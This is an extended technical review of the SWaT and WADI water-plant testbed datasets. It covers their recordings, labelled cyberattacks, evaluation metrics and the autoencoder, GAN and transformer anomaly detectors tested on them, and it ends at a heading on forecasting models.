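# Detecting attacks and faults in the SWaT and WADI water testbeds with learned anomaly detectors

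## The two water testbeds and the detection task

Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) and Water Distribution (WADI) are small working water plants in Singapore. iTrust, a cybersecurity research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, built them so that researchers could study attacks on water systems without using a real city's supply. It recorded readings from both plants for days, first in normal operation and then while its own researchers attacked them, and it shares the recordings on request. The recordings have become standard test data for anomaly detectors, programs that learn how a system normally behaves and raise an alarm when it deviates from that behaviour.

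Data from industrial control systems are scarce because plant owners rarely share them. In *Using Datasets from Industrial Control Systems for Cyber Security Research and Education*, Lin, Verwer and colleagues (2020) attribute this to concern for plant safety and customer privacy. By the end of August 2019, iTrust had handled 450 download requests from 52 countries. Of these, 412 included SWaT and 178 included WADI.

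### How the plants work

Control in a water plant runs in a loop. A sensor turns a physical quantity, such as the level in a tank, into an electronic value. A programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer, reads that value and commands the actuators, such as pumps and valves, which act on the process. The actuators change the level, and the sensor measures it again. Operators watch the process on screens called human-machine interfaces, and a supervisory (SCADA) workstation monitors the whole plant and can override a PLC's program. A server called the historian stores the readings over time, and the detectors use this record.

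SWaT opened in March 2015 and treats about 19 litres a minute. Each of its stages has its own PLC, which runs that stage autonomously, according to *SWaT* (2016), an early paper on the testbed. Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017), in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, list 51 sensors and actuators. These are spread unevenly over the six stages set out in iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*:

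| Stage | What happens to the water | Variables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raw water fills a storage tank | 5 |
| 2 | Chemical dosing disinfects it and balances its pH | 11 |
| 3 | Ultrafiltration membranes remove particles larger than 0.1 µm | 9 |
| 4 | Ultraviolet lamps remove chlorine, which would damage the next membranes | 9 |
| 5 | Reverse osmosis splits it into clean permeate and a reject stream | 13 |
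| 6 | Two tanks store the streams; reject water washes back through the stage 3 membranes | 4 |

Twenty-five of the variables are sensor readings and 26 are actuator states. Several data columns barely change because eight of the pumps are backups, another was not used during the recording, and one more did not yet exist.

The first tank illustrates what a detector has to learn. The first digit of each component's code is its stage. LIT101 measures the level in the tank, the valve MV101 lets raw water in, and the pump P101 sends water on to stage 2. Lin and colleagues fitted a model to the normal data and recovered a repeating cycle in which the level climbs slowly, then quickly, holds steady, falls quickly and starts to climb again. They also found that the level never falls quickly while the valve is closed and the pump is off. A fast fall then would point to a leak, a faulty sensor or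 a false reading, even if the level stayed within its usual range.

Such dependencies also exist between stages. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, plot an hour of readings from around the time the stage 3 membranes are washed. A pump in stage 6 starts, a flow meter beside it responds, and a valve and a pressure sensor in stage 3 move at nearly the same time. Someone monitoring only stage 3 would see the pressure change but not its cause.

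WADI opened in July 2016 and moves about 38 litres of water a minute. According to iTrust's *Water Distribution (WaDi)*, stage 1 stores raw water in two tanks. In stage 2, the water rises to two elevated reservoirs, then flows to six consumer tanks by gravity or with booster pumps. A preset demand pattern simulates a town's customers. Once a consumer tank is full, its water drains into the return tank in stage 3 and goes back to stage 1.

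WADI's raw water tanks can take in SWaT's reverse-osmosis permeate as well as the public supply, an arrangement that iTrust calls Cross-Over mode. This lets researchers study how problems in treatment spread into distribution, but the standard recordings do not capture this. WADI did not exist when iTrust recorded SWaT in December 2015, and Goh and colleagues discarded the treated water to imitate distribution.

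### The recordings and their versions

The SWaT recording runs from the afternoon of 22 December 2015 to the afternoon of 2 January 2016, with one reading per second of all 51 variables. Every description of it gives seven normal days followed by four days with attacks, but the files are divided slightly differently. *HFN* (2022), a paper on a graph-based detector, lists 496,800 normal readings and 449,919 from the attack period, or about 5.75 and 5.2 days at one reading per second.

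Goh and colleagues logged when each attack started and ended, and labelled the readings by hand from that log. A label therefore marks when someone was attacking the plant, and the water may take longer to recover. Goh and colleagues count 36 attacks, while iTrust now counts 41. By the figures in *DKD-KAN* (Alikhani, 2026), attack labels cover 54,621 readings, which is about fifteen hours, or 12% of the attack file.

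WADI's recording covers fourteen normal days and two days with 15 attacks, again at one reading per second. Attacks take up far less of it than of SWaT's recording. They cover 9,948 readings, which is just under 6% of the attack file and less than three hours.

Most papers use the December 2015 SWaT data, which come in two versions. iTrust's researchers started recording while the plant was emptying a storage tank, and for the first 30 minutes the level in the first tank changed although no water was flowing in or out. In its *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* dataset notes, iTrust classifies this as maintenance rather than normal operation, so version 1 omits the half hour that version 0 keeps. Later releases are used less often as benchmarks. Two from 2019 each contain three hours of normal operation and one hour with six attacks. In December 2023 iTrust ran both plants for 105 hours, 100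 of them in Cross-Over mode, but without attacks, so the only joint recording can be used to train detectors but not to test whether they detect attacks.

WADI changed more. In December 2019 iTrust released a second version that left out readings from periods when the plant was unstable, as it explains in its *Water Distribution (WaDi)* dataset notes. The new version also added attack labels and corrected dates in the attack table. Until then, researchers had to build the labels themselves from a timetable that, as Alikhani points out, placed some attacks at the wrong times.

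The cut removed more than a third of the normal recording, close to five days. *DAICS* (2020) gives 1,209,610 records for the first version, which matches fourteen days of one-second readings almost exactly, and *HFN* gives 784,571 training readings for the second. The cut has a sound reason, since a detector trained on unstable hours may learn to treat instability as normal. But working plants have unstable hours too, and a detector trained on the second version has fewer examples of them to learn from. The cut also leaves a gap in the series. The documentation of timesead, a software library that loads such datasets, places the gap after about 336,000 readings. By default, the library treats the two sides as separate recordings, so that no training example runs across the gap.

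Both versions are still in use. *Dynamic Reward Scaling for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) trains on the shortened version, while the sample counts in Lee and colleagues' 2026 paper fit only the full fourteen days. Two papers that report results on WADI may therefore have trained on quite different amounts of normal operation.

Papers may also disagree about how many variables the plant has. Alikhani traces the usual discrepancy to four empty columns. The original file has 130 columns, or 127 without the date, time and row number. Four of those 127 are empty, which leaves 123 real sensors and actuators. Papers that report 127 variables have kept the empty columns, which do little harm because they contain nothing to learn. The selection of 112 variables that *GT-PSSM* (2026) uses, following earlier work, matters more, because a detector cannot react to a change in a variable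 it never receives.

### Preparing the data

Most later papers copy their data preparation from *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Deng and Hooi, 2021), which introduced the Graph Deviation Network (GDN), a widely used detector. To speed up training, Deng and Hooi replaced every ten seconds of readings with their median and gave each new step the most common label from those ten seconds. This seems to do little harm to detection. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) calls the tenfold reduction standard practice and cites an earlier detector whose accuracy was largely unchanged by it. WADI's shortest attacks last about two minutes, so they still span about twelve steps.

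Deng and Hooi also removed the first six hours of each normal recording. Goh and colleagues had emptied all of SWaT's tanks before they began recording, and the first tank took about five hours to fill, while the tanks in stages 3 and 4 took about six. The plant behaves differently while its tanks fill from empty than it does in the rest of the recording. Deng and Hooi used the same six hours for WADI, although the fill times were measured only on SWaT; timesead removes five hours.

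This leaves 47,520 training steps and 44,991 test steps for SWaT, and 118,800 training steps and 17,280 test steps for WADI. Deng and Hooi report five fewer steps in each case, which matches the five earlier steps their model needs before its first prediction. Researchers then usually rescale the variables, so that a tank level in millimetres and a valve state of 1 or 2 have comparable ranges, and set aside 10 or 20% of the normal data for validation, which means tuning the model and choosing when to stop training.

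Some papers also treat individual variables by hand. *GT-PSSM* drops two SWaT variables from the dosing stage, a conductivity sensor and a pump, because their normal behaviour differs noticeably between the training and test recordings. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* keeps the WADI variables that are nearly constant in normal operation, about a quarter of the total, on the grounds that attacks show up in them. It also caps extreme values, because one WADI sensor was recalibrated between the two files and another stayed at zero for the whole normal recording.

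### The detection task

The detector trains only on the normal recording. It then receives the attack recording without the labels and has to mark each time step as normal or anomalous. Its output is then scored against the labels.

The detectors are not trained on the labelled attacks. Deng and Hooi give two reasons: historical plant data contain hardly any labelled anomalies, and anomalies are too varied and unpredictable for past ones to represent future ones. A detector trained on fifteen known attacks would therefore be little help against a different kind. Goh and colleagues add that in data from a real plant, faults and attacks "can only be assumed at best", because nobody has logged them. An operator who wanted labelled attacks for training would first have to stage them on the plant.

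Alikhani instead leaves out the normal SWaT file and splits the attack file, using about 360,000 readings for training and 90,000 for testing. Results from such a split are hard to compare with the others because the model was trained on labelled attacks from the same few days in the same plant.

Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, write the usual task down formally. In slightly simplified notation, let $x_{i,t}$ be the reading of variable $i$ at time step $t$, and let $\hat{x}_{i,t}$ be the value that a model trained on normal data gives for it. Some models forecast this value from the preceding readings. Others compress a window of readings and rebuild it. Either way the residual is the difference between what the sensor showed and what the model gave:

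$$r_{i,t} = |x_{i,t} - \hat{x}_{i,t}|$$

If the model predicts 800 mm of water in the first tank and the sensor reads 650, the residual is 150 mm. The 51 variables give 51 residuals at every step, which the detector has to reduce to a single anomaly score. Detectors commonly put the residuals on a shared scale and take the largest, since an attack may disturb only one variable. If the score exceeds a fixed threshold, the detector flags the step. Deng and Hooi set their threshold at the highest score in the validation data. Those data are normal, so they choose the threshold without using any knowledge of the attacks.

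All of this assumes that the training recording contains no anomalies and that later normal operation resembles the normal operation in that recording. Neither assumption fully holds for the testbeds. In *GNNs for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Bello, Chiarlone and colleagues (2026) list wrong labels and shifts in the data among SWaT's limitations, but still consider it a useful benchmark for researchers who also examine the detections themselves.

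### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a recording has 1,000 time steps and attacks occupy 120 of them, roughly SWaT's proportion. A detector flags 100 steps, with this result:

| | Attack steps | Normal steps |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 860 |

Precision is the share of flagged steps that belong to attacks: 80 of 100, or 0.80. Recall is the share of attack steps that the detector flagged: 80 of 120, or 0.67. The two pull against each other, because a lower threshold catches more of the attacks and usually brings in more false alarms. F1 combines them in their harmonic mean,

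$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which here comes to 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a detector cannot make up for very poor recall with perfect precision.

Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, would be a poor measure of a detector's performance. It is 94% in this example, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have zero recall and still reach 88% accuracy, or about 94% on WADI, where attacks are rarer.

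The false-positive rate is the share of normal steps that the detector flags, in this case 20 of 880, or 2.3%. At one step every ten seconds, a day has 8,640 steps, so at this rate the detector would flag nearly 200 of them on a day when nothing was wrong.

All these figures depend on the threshold, but ROC-AUC does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack step has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal step. For example, if two attack steps score 9 and 4 and three normal steps score 1, 3 and 5, the attack step scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. A high ROC-AUC means that the scores separate attacks from normal operation well, but someone still has to find a threshold that uses this separation.

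The F1 in this example is point-wise, meaning that each time step counts separately. Many papers instead apply point adjustment, which counts every step in an attack segment as detected if the detector flags any of them, so point-adjusted and point-wise F1 scores are not comparable.

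## The recorded attacks and what makes them hard to detect

For each attack on SWaT, iTrust's researchers chose which sensors or actuators to interfere with and what physical result they wanted, such as an overflowing tank or a damaged pump. Goh and colleagues call each affected sensor or actuator an attack point. They sort the attacks by the number of points and by whether those points lie in one stage of the plant or several:

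| Category | Attack points | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Single-stage single-point | One | 26 |
| Single-stage multi-point | Two or more in the same stage | 4 |
| Multi-stage single-point | One in each of several stages | 2 |
| Multi-stage multi-point | Several in each of two or more stages | 4 |

The definition of multi-stage single-point attacks follows *MTS-DVGAN* (2023), because Goh and colleagues' own wording barely separates them from the multi-stage multi-point ones.

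*Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes SWaT's multi-stage attacks as acting on different stages of the water plant at the same time. In cybersecurity, the term usually means an intrusion that unfolds in successive steps. Only six of the 36 attacks are multi-stage, so SWaT offers little evidence on how well a detector handles coordinated disturbances, and a detector could miss all six and still find 83% of the attacks.

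iTrust does not explain why its dataset page lists 41 attacks instead of the 36 in Goh and colleagues' paper. The likeliest reason is that iTrust's list numbers every attempt, including some that had no physical effect, and that the paper leaves five of these out. *Intrusion Detection in Binary Process Data* (2020) fits this explanation. It counts 41 attacks but repeats the four category counts, which add up to 36, so five attacks belong to no category. It also reports that 18 of the 41 had no observable influence on the process. Since 18 is far more than five, the 36 probably still include attacks that left little trace in the readings, and a detector that works from those readings has little chance of finding them. In *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks* (2019), for example, both the new detector and the earlier one used for comparison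 missed attacks 4, 13 and 14.

### WADI's attacks

iTrust counts 15 attacks, but *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) counts 14 events, lasting between 1.5 and 29 minutes, probably because two attacks run together in the labels used. *Cloud-edge collaborative data anomaly detection in industrial sensor networks* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the attacks into 14 types, which include switching actuators on or off and stopping the chemical dosing.

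Two of the recorded attacks are well documented, and both began in stage 1. *Learning Graph Structures with Transformer for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes one in which an inlet valve opened for 25 minutes and the raw water tank overflowed. *MAD-GAN* (2019) describes another, in which the raw water tank's level reading was falsely low. The stage 1 controller took in more water and stopped sending any to stage 2, while stage 2 kept supplying the consumer tanks.

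*Investigation of Cyber Attacks on a Water Distribution System* (2019) covers a separate series of six attacks on the same plant. They are not the 15 in the recording, but they show what such attacks aim at:

| Stage | Affected variable | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level reading in the raw water tank | No water flows to the elevated reservoirs |
| 1 | Inlet valve closed | No water enters the raw water tank |
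| 1 | Another valve closed | Consumers receive no water |
| 2 | Level reading | Consumers receive no water; pump damage |
| 1 and 2 | Water quality reading and a valve | Contaminated water enters an elevated reservoir |
| 2 | Two consumer valves half open | Consumer tanks fill only intermittently |

Most of these attacks are aimed at the supply to consumers, whereas the SWaT attacks that researchers describe in detail are mostly aimed at tanks and pumps inside the plant.

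### Readings that look normal one at a time

In normal operation, water flows into SWaT's first tank only after the level has fallen. During one attack, the inlet valve MV101 stayed open while the tank was full, and the tank overflowed. High inflow and a high water level are each normal, but not at the same time. Chen, Feng and Wirjanto (2023), in *Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection via Dynamic Graph Forecasting*, found that a model forecasting the readings made only small errors during this attack, because the readings followed the same trapezoid-shaped curve as in earlier cycles. They detected the attack with a second model, which forecasts how closely the variables resemble one another. They report many similar cases in SWaT and WADI.

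During WADI's 25-minute valve attack, an operator who checked only the valve would see nothing unusual, because an open valve is a normal state.

Other attacks are hard to detect because they are small. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes three of WADI's 15 attacks as changes smaller than one standard deviation of the normal process noise, and argues that they limit the recall of any detector trained without labels. This holds for detectors that judge each time step separately. But if the noise is roughly independent between steps, averaging $n$ steps reduces its standard deviation from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. A steady shift of $0.5\sigma$, too small to detect in a single step, would be five times the standard deviation of the noise in a 100-step average. A detector that averages could therefore find such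 an attack if it lasted long enough, although the alarm would come late.

### Effects that lag behind the labels

Goh and colleagues mention that some attacks do not take effect immediately, so the plant may still look normal when the label begins.

One example is an attack on the tank in stage 3. From 12:08 to 12:15, the level reading LIT301 was falsely high, at 1,100 mm. The controller responded to the apparent surplus by pumping water on to stage 4, and the real level fell below its low mark. Had the attack continued, the tank would have run empty, damaging the pumps and stopping the plant's output. The recording contains the false level, so a detector has to detect that this level disagrees with the flows in and out of the tank.

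Because of such delays, the sequence-to-sequence paper counts an alarm up to 15 minutes after an attack ends as a detection. This is reasonable, since an operator would still want the alarm, but it makes the paper's detection count more lenient than one that includes only alarms raised during the labelled attack period.

The effects of an attack also spread through the plant. After the inlet valve opened in WADI, the inflow to stage 1 rose, and the disturbance then reached the flow and pressure readings in stage 2. *MAD-GAN* gives an example from SWaT, where a false level reading in stage 4 can reduce the output of the whole plant. This spread gives a detector more readings that could reveal an attack, but the detector may place the attack in the wrong part of the plant. In SWaT's attack 35, the attack point was in stage 1, but the sequence-to-sequence detector raised its alarm in stage 3.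 A valve stuck open by a fault would also disturb the readings downstream, so the spread alone does not distinguish a fault from an attack.

### Slow recovery

On the evening of 29 December 2015, an attack intended to make SWaT's first tank overflow held the tank's level reading at a false 700 mm for 12 minutes while its outlet pump was off. According to Goh and colleagues, the disturbance continued over the next hour, and the readings took nearly two hours to settle.

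The labels mark only the 12 minutes as an attack. At one step every ten seconds, that is 72 attack steps, followed by up to 700 steps labelled normal while the plant is still recovering. A detector that flagged the whole disturbance would have a precision of about 9% on this stretch, although most of its apparent false alarms would be responses to a real disturbance.

*Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) plots the first tank's level around attack 30, which was meant to empty the tank. The plant again took a long time to return to its normal cycle. Goh and colleagues found that the plant settled faster after simpler attacks, such as those on flow rates.

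The experimenters let the plant settle after some of the attacks but ran a few ten-minute attacks in a row, with only ten minutes between them. Those gaps are labeled as normal operation, though the plant may have been recovering throughout. A missed attack in such a series is also harder to interpret, because its effects overlap with those of the attack before it.

### One attack of about ten hours

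SWaT's shortest attack lasted about two minutes. The longest, attack 28, covers about 34,900 one-second readings in the labels, or 9.7 hours. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) calculates that this attack makes up around 65% of all anomalous time steps. The other attacks lasted a little over nine minutes on average.

This strongly affects any score that counts time steps. A detector that found only the long attack and raised no false alarms would have a recall of about 0.64 and a point-wise F1 of 0.78. A detector that found every attack except the long one, also with no false alarms, would have an F1 of only 0.53, although it would be far more useful to an operator.

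Published descriptions of SWaT often leave out this attack. Goh and colleagues write that the attacks lasted from a few minutes to an hour, and *MAD-GAN* gives a range of 2 to 25 minutes. Garg and colleagues appear to have removed it from their test data. Their version of the recording is about 35,000 steps shorter than the full one, its longest event lasts 28 minutes, and anomalies make up 4.65% of it instead of 12%. Results on the shortened version depend much more on the short attacks, so they can't be compared with results on the full recording.

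WADI has no such outlier. Its attacks last 11 minutes on average, and the longest accounts for less than a fifth of the total attack time.

### Comparison with server and spacecraft recordings

Papers on SWaT and WADI often test their detectors on three other recordings as well. The Server Machine Dataset (SMD) contains measurements from 28 computers at a large internet company. SMAP and MSL contain telemetry from two NASA spacecraft, the Soil Moisture Active Passive satellite and the Mars Science Laboratory rover. The figures below come mainly from Garg and colleagues and from *AnomalyBERT* (2023), with the long attack included for SWaT:

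| Recording | Separate units | Variables per unit | Share of test steps that are anomalous | Length of anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 1 | 51 | 12.1% | 2 minutes to 10 hours |
| WADI | 1 | 123 | 5.8% | 1.5 to 29 minutes |
| SMD | 28 | 38 | 4.2% | 2 minutes to 53 hours |
| SMAP | 55 | 25 | 12.8% | 31 minutes to 70 hours |
| MSL | 27 | 55 | 10.5% | 11 minutes to 19 hours |

Chen, Feng and Wirjanto compare ten detectors on SWaT, WADI, SMAP, MSL and SMD. All ten have a lower F1 on WADI than on either SMAP or MSL, and nine have a lower F1 on WADI than on SMD. The results for SWaT are mixed. Six detectors do worse on SWaT than on SMD, but only five do worse on it than on SMAP. The scores are point-adjusted, which favours recordings with long anomalies because a long anomaly gives a detector more chances of a hit. WADI's attacks are short, so some of its apparent difficulty may come from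 this way of scoring.

*Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (Wu and Keogh, 2020) gives another reason to expect the server and spacecraft data to be easier. Wu and Keogh call an anomaly detection problem trivial if one line of code can solve it using only basic operations, such as a mean, a maximum or the difference between neighbouring values. By this definition, most of SMD's 28 problems are trivial. In about half of the NASA cases, the anomaly differs from normal readings by many orders of magnitude, and in others a varying signal suddenly becomes constant. They estimate that perhaps 10% of the NASA examples are even mildly challenging.

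They also find wrong labels, unrealistically dense anomalies, and anomalies that tend to come near the end of a recording. In three of the NASA series, one continuous anomaly fills more than half of the test data. Later papers have taken up the criticism. *PaAno* (2026), for instance, uses TSB-AD, a corrected collection of benchmarks, partly because some readings labelled as anomalies in the older sets look no different from normal ones.

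However, Wu and Keogh could see the labels when they wrote their lines of code. They picked the variable to examine and adjusted the constants until the anomaly stood out, whereas a detector has to find it among 38 variables without that guidance. A problem that is trivial in hindsight can therefore still be difficult for an automatic method. Wu and Keogh's examples also come from the NASA data, SMD and two collections from Yahoo and Numenta, so they do not show that the water recordings are free of the same flaws. SWaT's long attack is a case of unrealistic density, though it fills about 8% of the test data rather than half.

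The recordings also differ in how closely their variables depend on one another. Chen, Chen and colleagues improved on earlier results much more for SWaT and WADI than for the NASA data. They attribute this to weaker links between the variables in SMAP, which describe fairly separate things such as radiation, temperature and computing activity. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, but the structure of the data supports it. As Garg and colleagues point out, each unit in SMAP and MSL has just one sensor, and the other variables encode commands sent to that unit. The sensor's readings therefore cannot be checked against those of another sensor in the unit.

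Chen, Feng and Wirjanto tested the difference more directly by running the two halves of their detector separately. These are the point-adjusted F1 scores:

| Part of the detector used | SWaT | WADI | SMAP | MSL | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of relationships between variables | 0.896 | 0.838 | 0.875 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| Forecast of the readings | 0.872 | 0.771 | 0.913 | 0.944 | 0.961 |

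Detectors work better with relationships on the two water recordings, SWaT and WADI, and with readings on the other three. The gap is clearest on WADI and fairly small on SWaT and MSL. Each threshold was chosen to give the best F1 on the test data, so the small gaps are weak evidence that one approach is better than the other.

Garg and colleagues disagree about the water data. They conclude from the published attack descriptions and their own plots that all of these recordings, including SWaT and WADI, contain mainly anomalies in which a variable departs from its own history. The two views are easier to reconcile because one attack can produce both kinds of anomaly. Chen, Feng and Wirjanto concede that the inlet valve attack on SWaT's first tank might also be visible as a break in the tank's usual pattern over time.

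Many SWaT attacks are easy to see. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems* notes that the attackers usually did not hide the changes they caused, so when an attack switched a pump, the change appeared in the data. This helps simple methods such as principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses the variables into a few weighted sums and rebuilds them from those. In *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), PCA reaches a ROC-AUC of 0.92 on SWaT, as high as the neural networks in the same table, and 0.85 on WADI. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) attributes PCA's success on SWaT to the many linear relationships between the testbed's sensors and actuators. The long attack probably contributes too, since a detector that ranked every time step of that attack above normal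 operation and scored the other attacks at random would reach 0.82.

An even simpler test is to flag any step at which a sensor leaves the range it had in the training data. Sarfraz and colleagues tried this on SWaT, WADI and SMD. On SWaT it caught 93% of the attack steps, but only 13% of the steps it flagged were attacks, hardly better than the 12% from flagging every step. These figures imply that it flagged about 86% of the recording. SWaT's normal readings evidently drift outside their training range too, which makes detection harder even when the attack itself is obvious.

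On WADI, the range check's performance depends on which variables it receives. With 127 variables, it did no better than chance. With the 112 used in some papers, it caught 49% of the attack steps, and 57% of its alarms were correct. On SMD, it caught 51% of the anomalous steps, but only 12% of its alarms were correct. This crude rule therefore did better on the 112 WADI variables than on SMD, even though Wu and Keogh consider most of SMD's problems trivial.

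The claim that the water data are harder than the server and spacecraft data is therefore best supported for WADI, where nearly all the detectors that Chen, Feng and Wirjanto compared scored lower, though even this depends on the scoring method and the choice of variables. The evidence does not support the claim for SWaT as a whole, because one long attack dominates the scores and many of the others are plainly visible. The SWaT attacks that are difficult to detect are mostly among the short ones, which together make up only about a third of the attack time.

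## Detectors that reconstruct or predict readings without a graph

The autoencoder is the simplest neural network for estimating what the plant's readings should be. It compresses a window of readings into a few numbers and rebuilds the window from them. Later models add memory, probabilistic modeling, adversarial training or attention to this design, and others forecast the next reading instead. Nearly all of these models learn the dependencies between sensors and actuators only in their weights, without a graph of which variable depends on which.

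### Inside an autoencoder

Fährmann, Damer and colleagues (2022) describe a small detector in *Lightweight Long Short-Term Memory Variational Auto-Encoder for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*. A fixed-length window slides along the recording. In their SWaT model, it holds four consecutive readings of 36 variables, or 144 numbers. They left out the other 15 variables because the normal values of those variables shift over time. The first half of the network, the encoder, turns the 144 numbers into 16, called the latent representation, and the second half, the decoder, turns the 16 back into 144.

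Training adjusts the network's weights until the output matches the input as closely as possible on normal windows. For a window of $w$ steps and $N$ variables, the loss is the mean squared error:

$$L = \frac{1}{wN}\sum_{t=1}^{w}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x_{i,t}-\hat{x}_{i,t}\right)^2$$

Sixteen numbers cannot encode 144 independent ones, so the network can reconstruct a window accurately only by using regularities in the data, such as the high flow that goes with an open valve. If a later window breaks those regularities, the network reconstructs it badly, so the same mean squared error can serve as the anomaly score.

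Take a tank with three variables, each on a scale from 0 to 1: its level, its inflow and its inlet valve, where 0 is closed and 1 is open. In normal operation the inflow is about 0.9 when the valve is open and zero when it is closed. Two latent numbers are then enough, one for the level and one for whether the tank is filling. Now suppose that the flow sensor shows 0.9 while the valve is closed. No setting of the two latent numbers produces that combination, and the output is a compromise:

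| Variable | Normal reading | Rebuilt | Squared error | Abnormal reading | Rebuilt | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Inflow | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.0004 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.2500 |
| Valve | 1 | 0.97 | 0.0009 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.2025 |
| Mean | | | 0.0005 | | | 0.1508 |

The score rises about 300-fold, although each reading is normal on its own. The model also reconstructs the valve as 45% open, which never happens in normal operation, and the error appears in both the valve and the flow sensor readings even if only one of them is at fault.

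The score still needs a threshold. Fährmann and colleagues tried two, the 99th percentile of the errors on the training data and the mean of those errors plus one standard deviation. On SWaT, their larger model had an F1 of 0.78 with the first threshold and 0.84 with the second.

### Memory, adversarial training and attention

A basic autoencoder treats a window as one long list of numbers. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network reads the window step by step and carries a summary of the earlier steps forward, so it accounts for their order. It also needs no extra weights for a longer window.

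An LSTM-VAE combines this memory with a variational autoencoder, whose encoder gives a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each latent number instead of a single value. The model draws a latent point $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and decodes that. Its loss has a second term, which penalises latent distributions $q(z|x)$ that stray far from a simple reference distribution $p(z)$:

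$$L = L_{\text{reconstruction}} + D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

In a basic autoencoder, two neighbouring latent points may decode into very different windows. Adding noise to the latent points forces neighbours to decode into similar windows, which should make the model less dependent on chance patterns in the training data.

The LSTM-VAE used in most comparisons was built for a robot that helps people eat. It reconstructs each reading as a probability distribution and scores how improbable the actual reading is. Fährmann and colleagues use a smaller network that reconstructs the readings directly. Their larger SWaT model has about 90,000 weights and trained in 38 minutes, against 2.4 million weights and 24 hours for an earlier LSTM-VAE. Its F1 was also higher, at 0.84 on SWaT and 0.44 on WADI, compared with 0.72 and 0.28 for the earlier model.

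*MAD-GAN* uses a generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial plant data, and the discriminator learns to tell this data from real normal data. Because the design has no encoder, the detector rebuilds a test window by starting from a random latent input and adjusting it until the generator's output resembles the window. The anomaly score is a weighted sum of the residual and the discriminator's output, averaged over overlapping windows.

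Li and colleagues, who developed MAD-GAN, treat recall as their main measure because they consider false alarms tolerable. Their highest-recall result on SWaT has 99.98% recall and 12.2% precision. Since attacks fill about 12% of the recording, this detector must have flagged almost all of it. On WADI the corresponding precision is 6.5%, again close to the share of attack steps. An operator learns nothing from an alarm that is almost always on, so these two results do not show that the model can detect attacks.

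In *USAD*, Audibert, Michiardi and colleagues (2020) add adversarial training to an autoencoder. They developed the model for the telecommunications company Orange, which wanted to supervise its IT systems automatically. As *Distinguishing indistinguishable attractors* (2026) explains, the model has one encoder and two decoders and trains in two phases. Both decoders first learn to rebuild the input. One then keeps learning to rebuild it, while the other learns to distinguish real windows from the first decoder's reconstructions. The score is a weighted sum of both reconstruction errors, and the adversarial training is meant to enlarge the error on unfamiliar windows.

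Published scores for USAD differ widely. *Ensemble neuroevolution based approach for multivariate time series anomaly detection* (2021) lists an F1 of 0.79 on SWaT and 0.23 on WADI, whereas Fährmann and colleagues list 0.85 and 0.43. Point adjustment probably explains the gap on SWaT. Recall rises from 66% to 74% while precision stays near 99%, as expected when the same alarms receive credit for whole attack segments.

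TranAD, by Tuli, Casale and Jennings (2022), in *TranAD*, replaces step-by-step memory with attention, which lets each time step draw directly on the others. The network computes three matrices from the window, called queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, and combines them:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{m}}\right)V$$

Here $m$ is the number of variables. The product $QK^{\top}$ measures how well each step's query matches each step's key. The softmax function turns these matches into weights that add up to 1, which are then used to average the values. The network can process all steps at once, which shortens training. Tuli and colleagues report training times up to 99% shorter than those of earlier models.

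TranAD is a transformer, a network built on attention, that reconstructs each window twice. It uses the error from the first pass as a "focus score" in the second, which concentrates attention on the parts it reconstructed badly. Tuli and colleagues added adversarial training because simpler transformers tend to miss anomalies that differ only slightly from normal data.

Two later studies reran some of these models without point adjustment. Their ROC-AUC values give little sign that the additions help on the water data:

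| Model | SWaT, *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm* | WADI, same study | SWaT, *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* | WADI, same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| USAD | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| TranAD | – | – | 0.97 | 0.72 |

The second study's autoencoder received summary statistics of each window, while USAD and TranAD received the readings themselves, so part of the autoencoder's lead may come from its inputs. Even so, USAD does not beat the plain autoencoder by more than 0.01 in either study.

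### Forecasting the next reading

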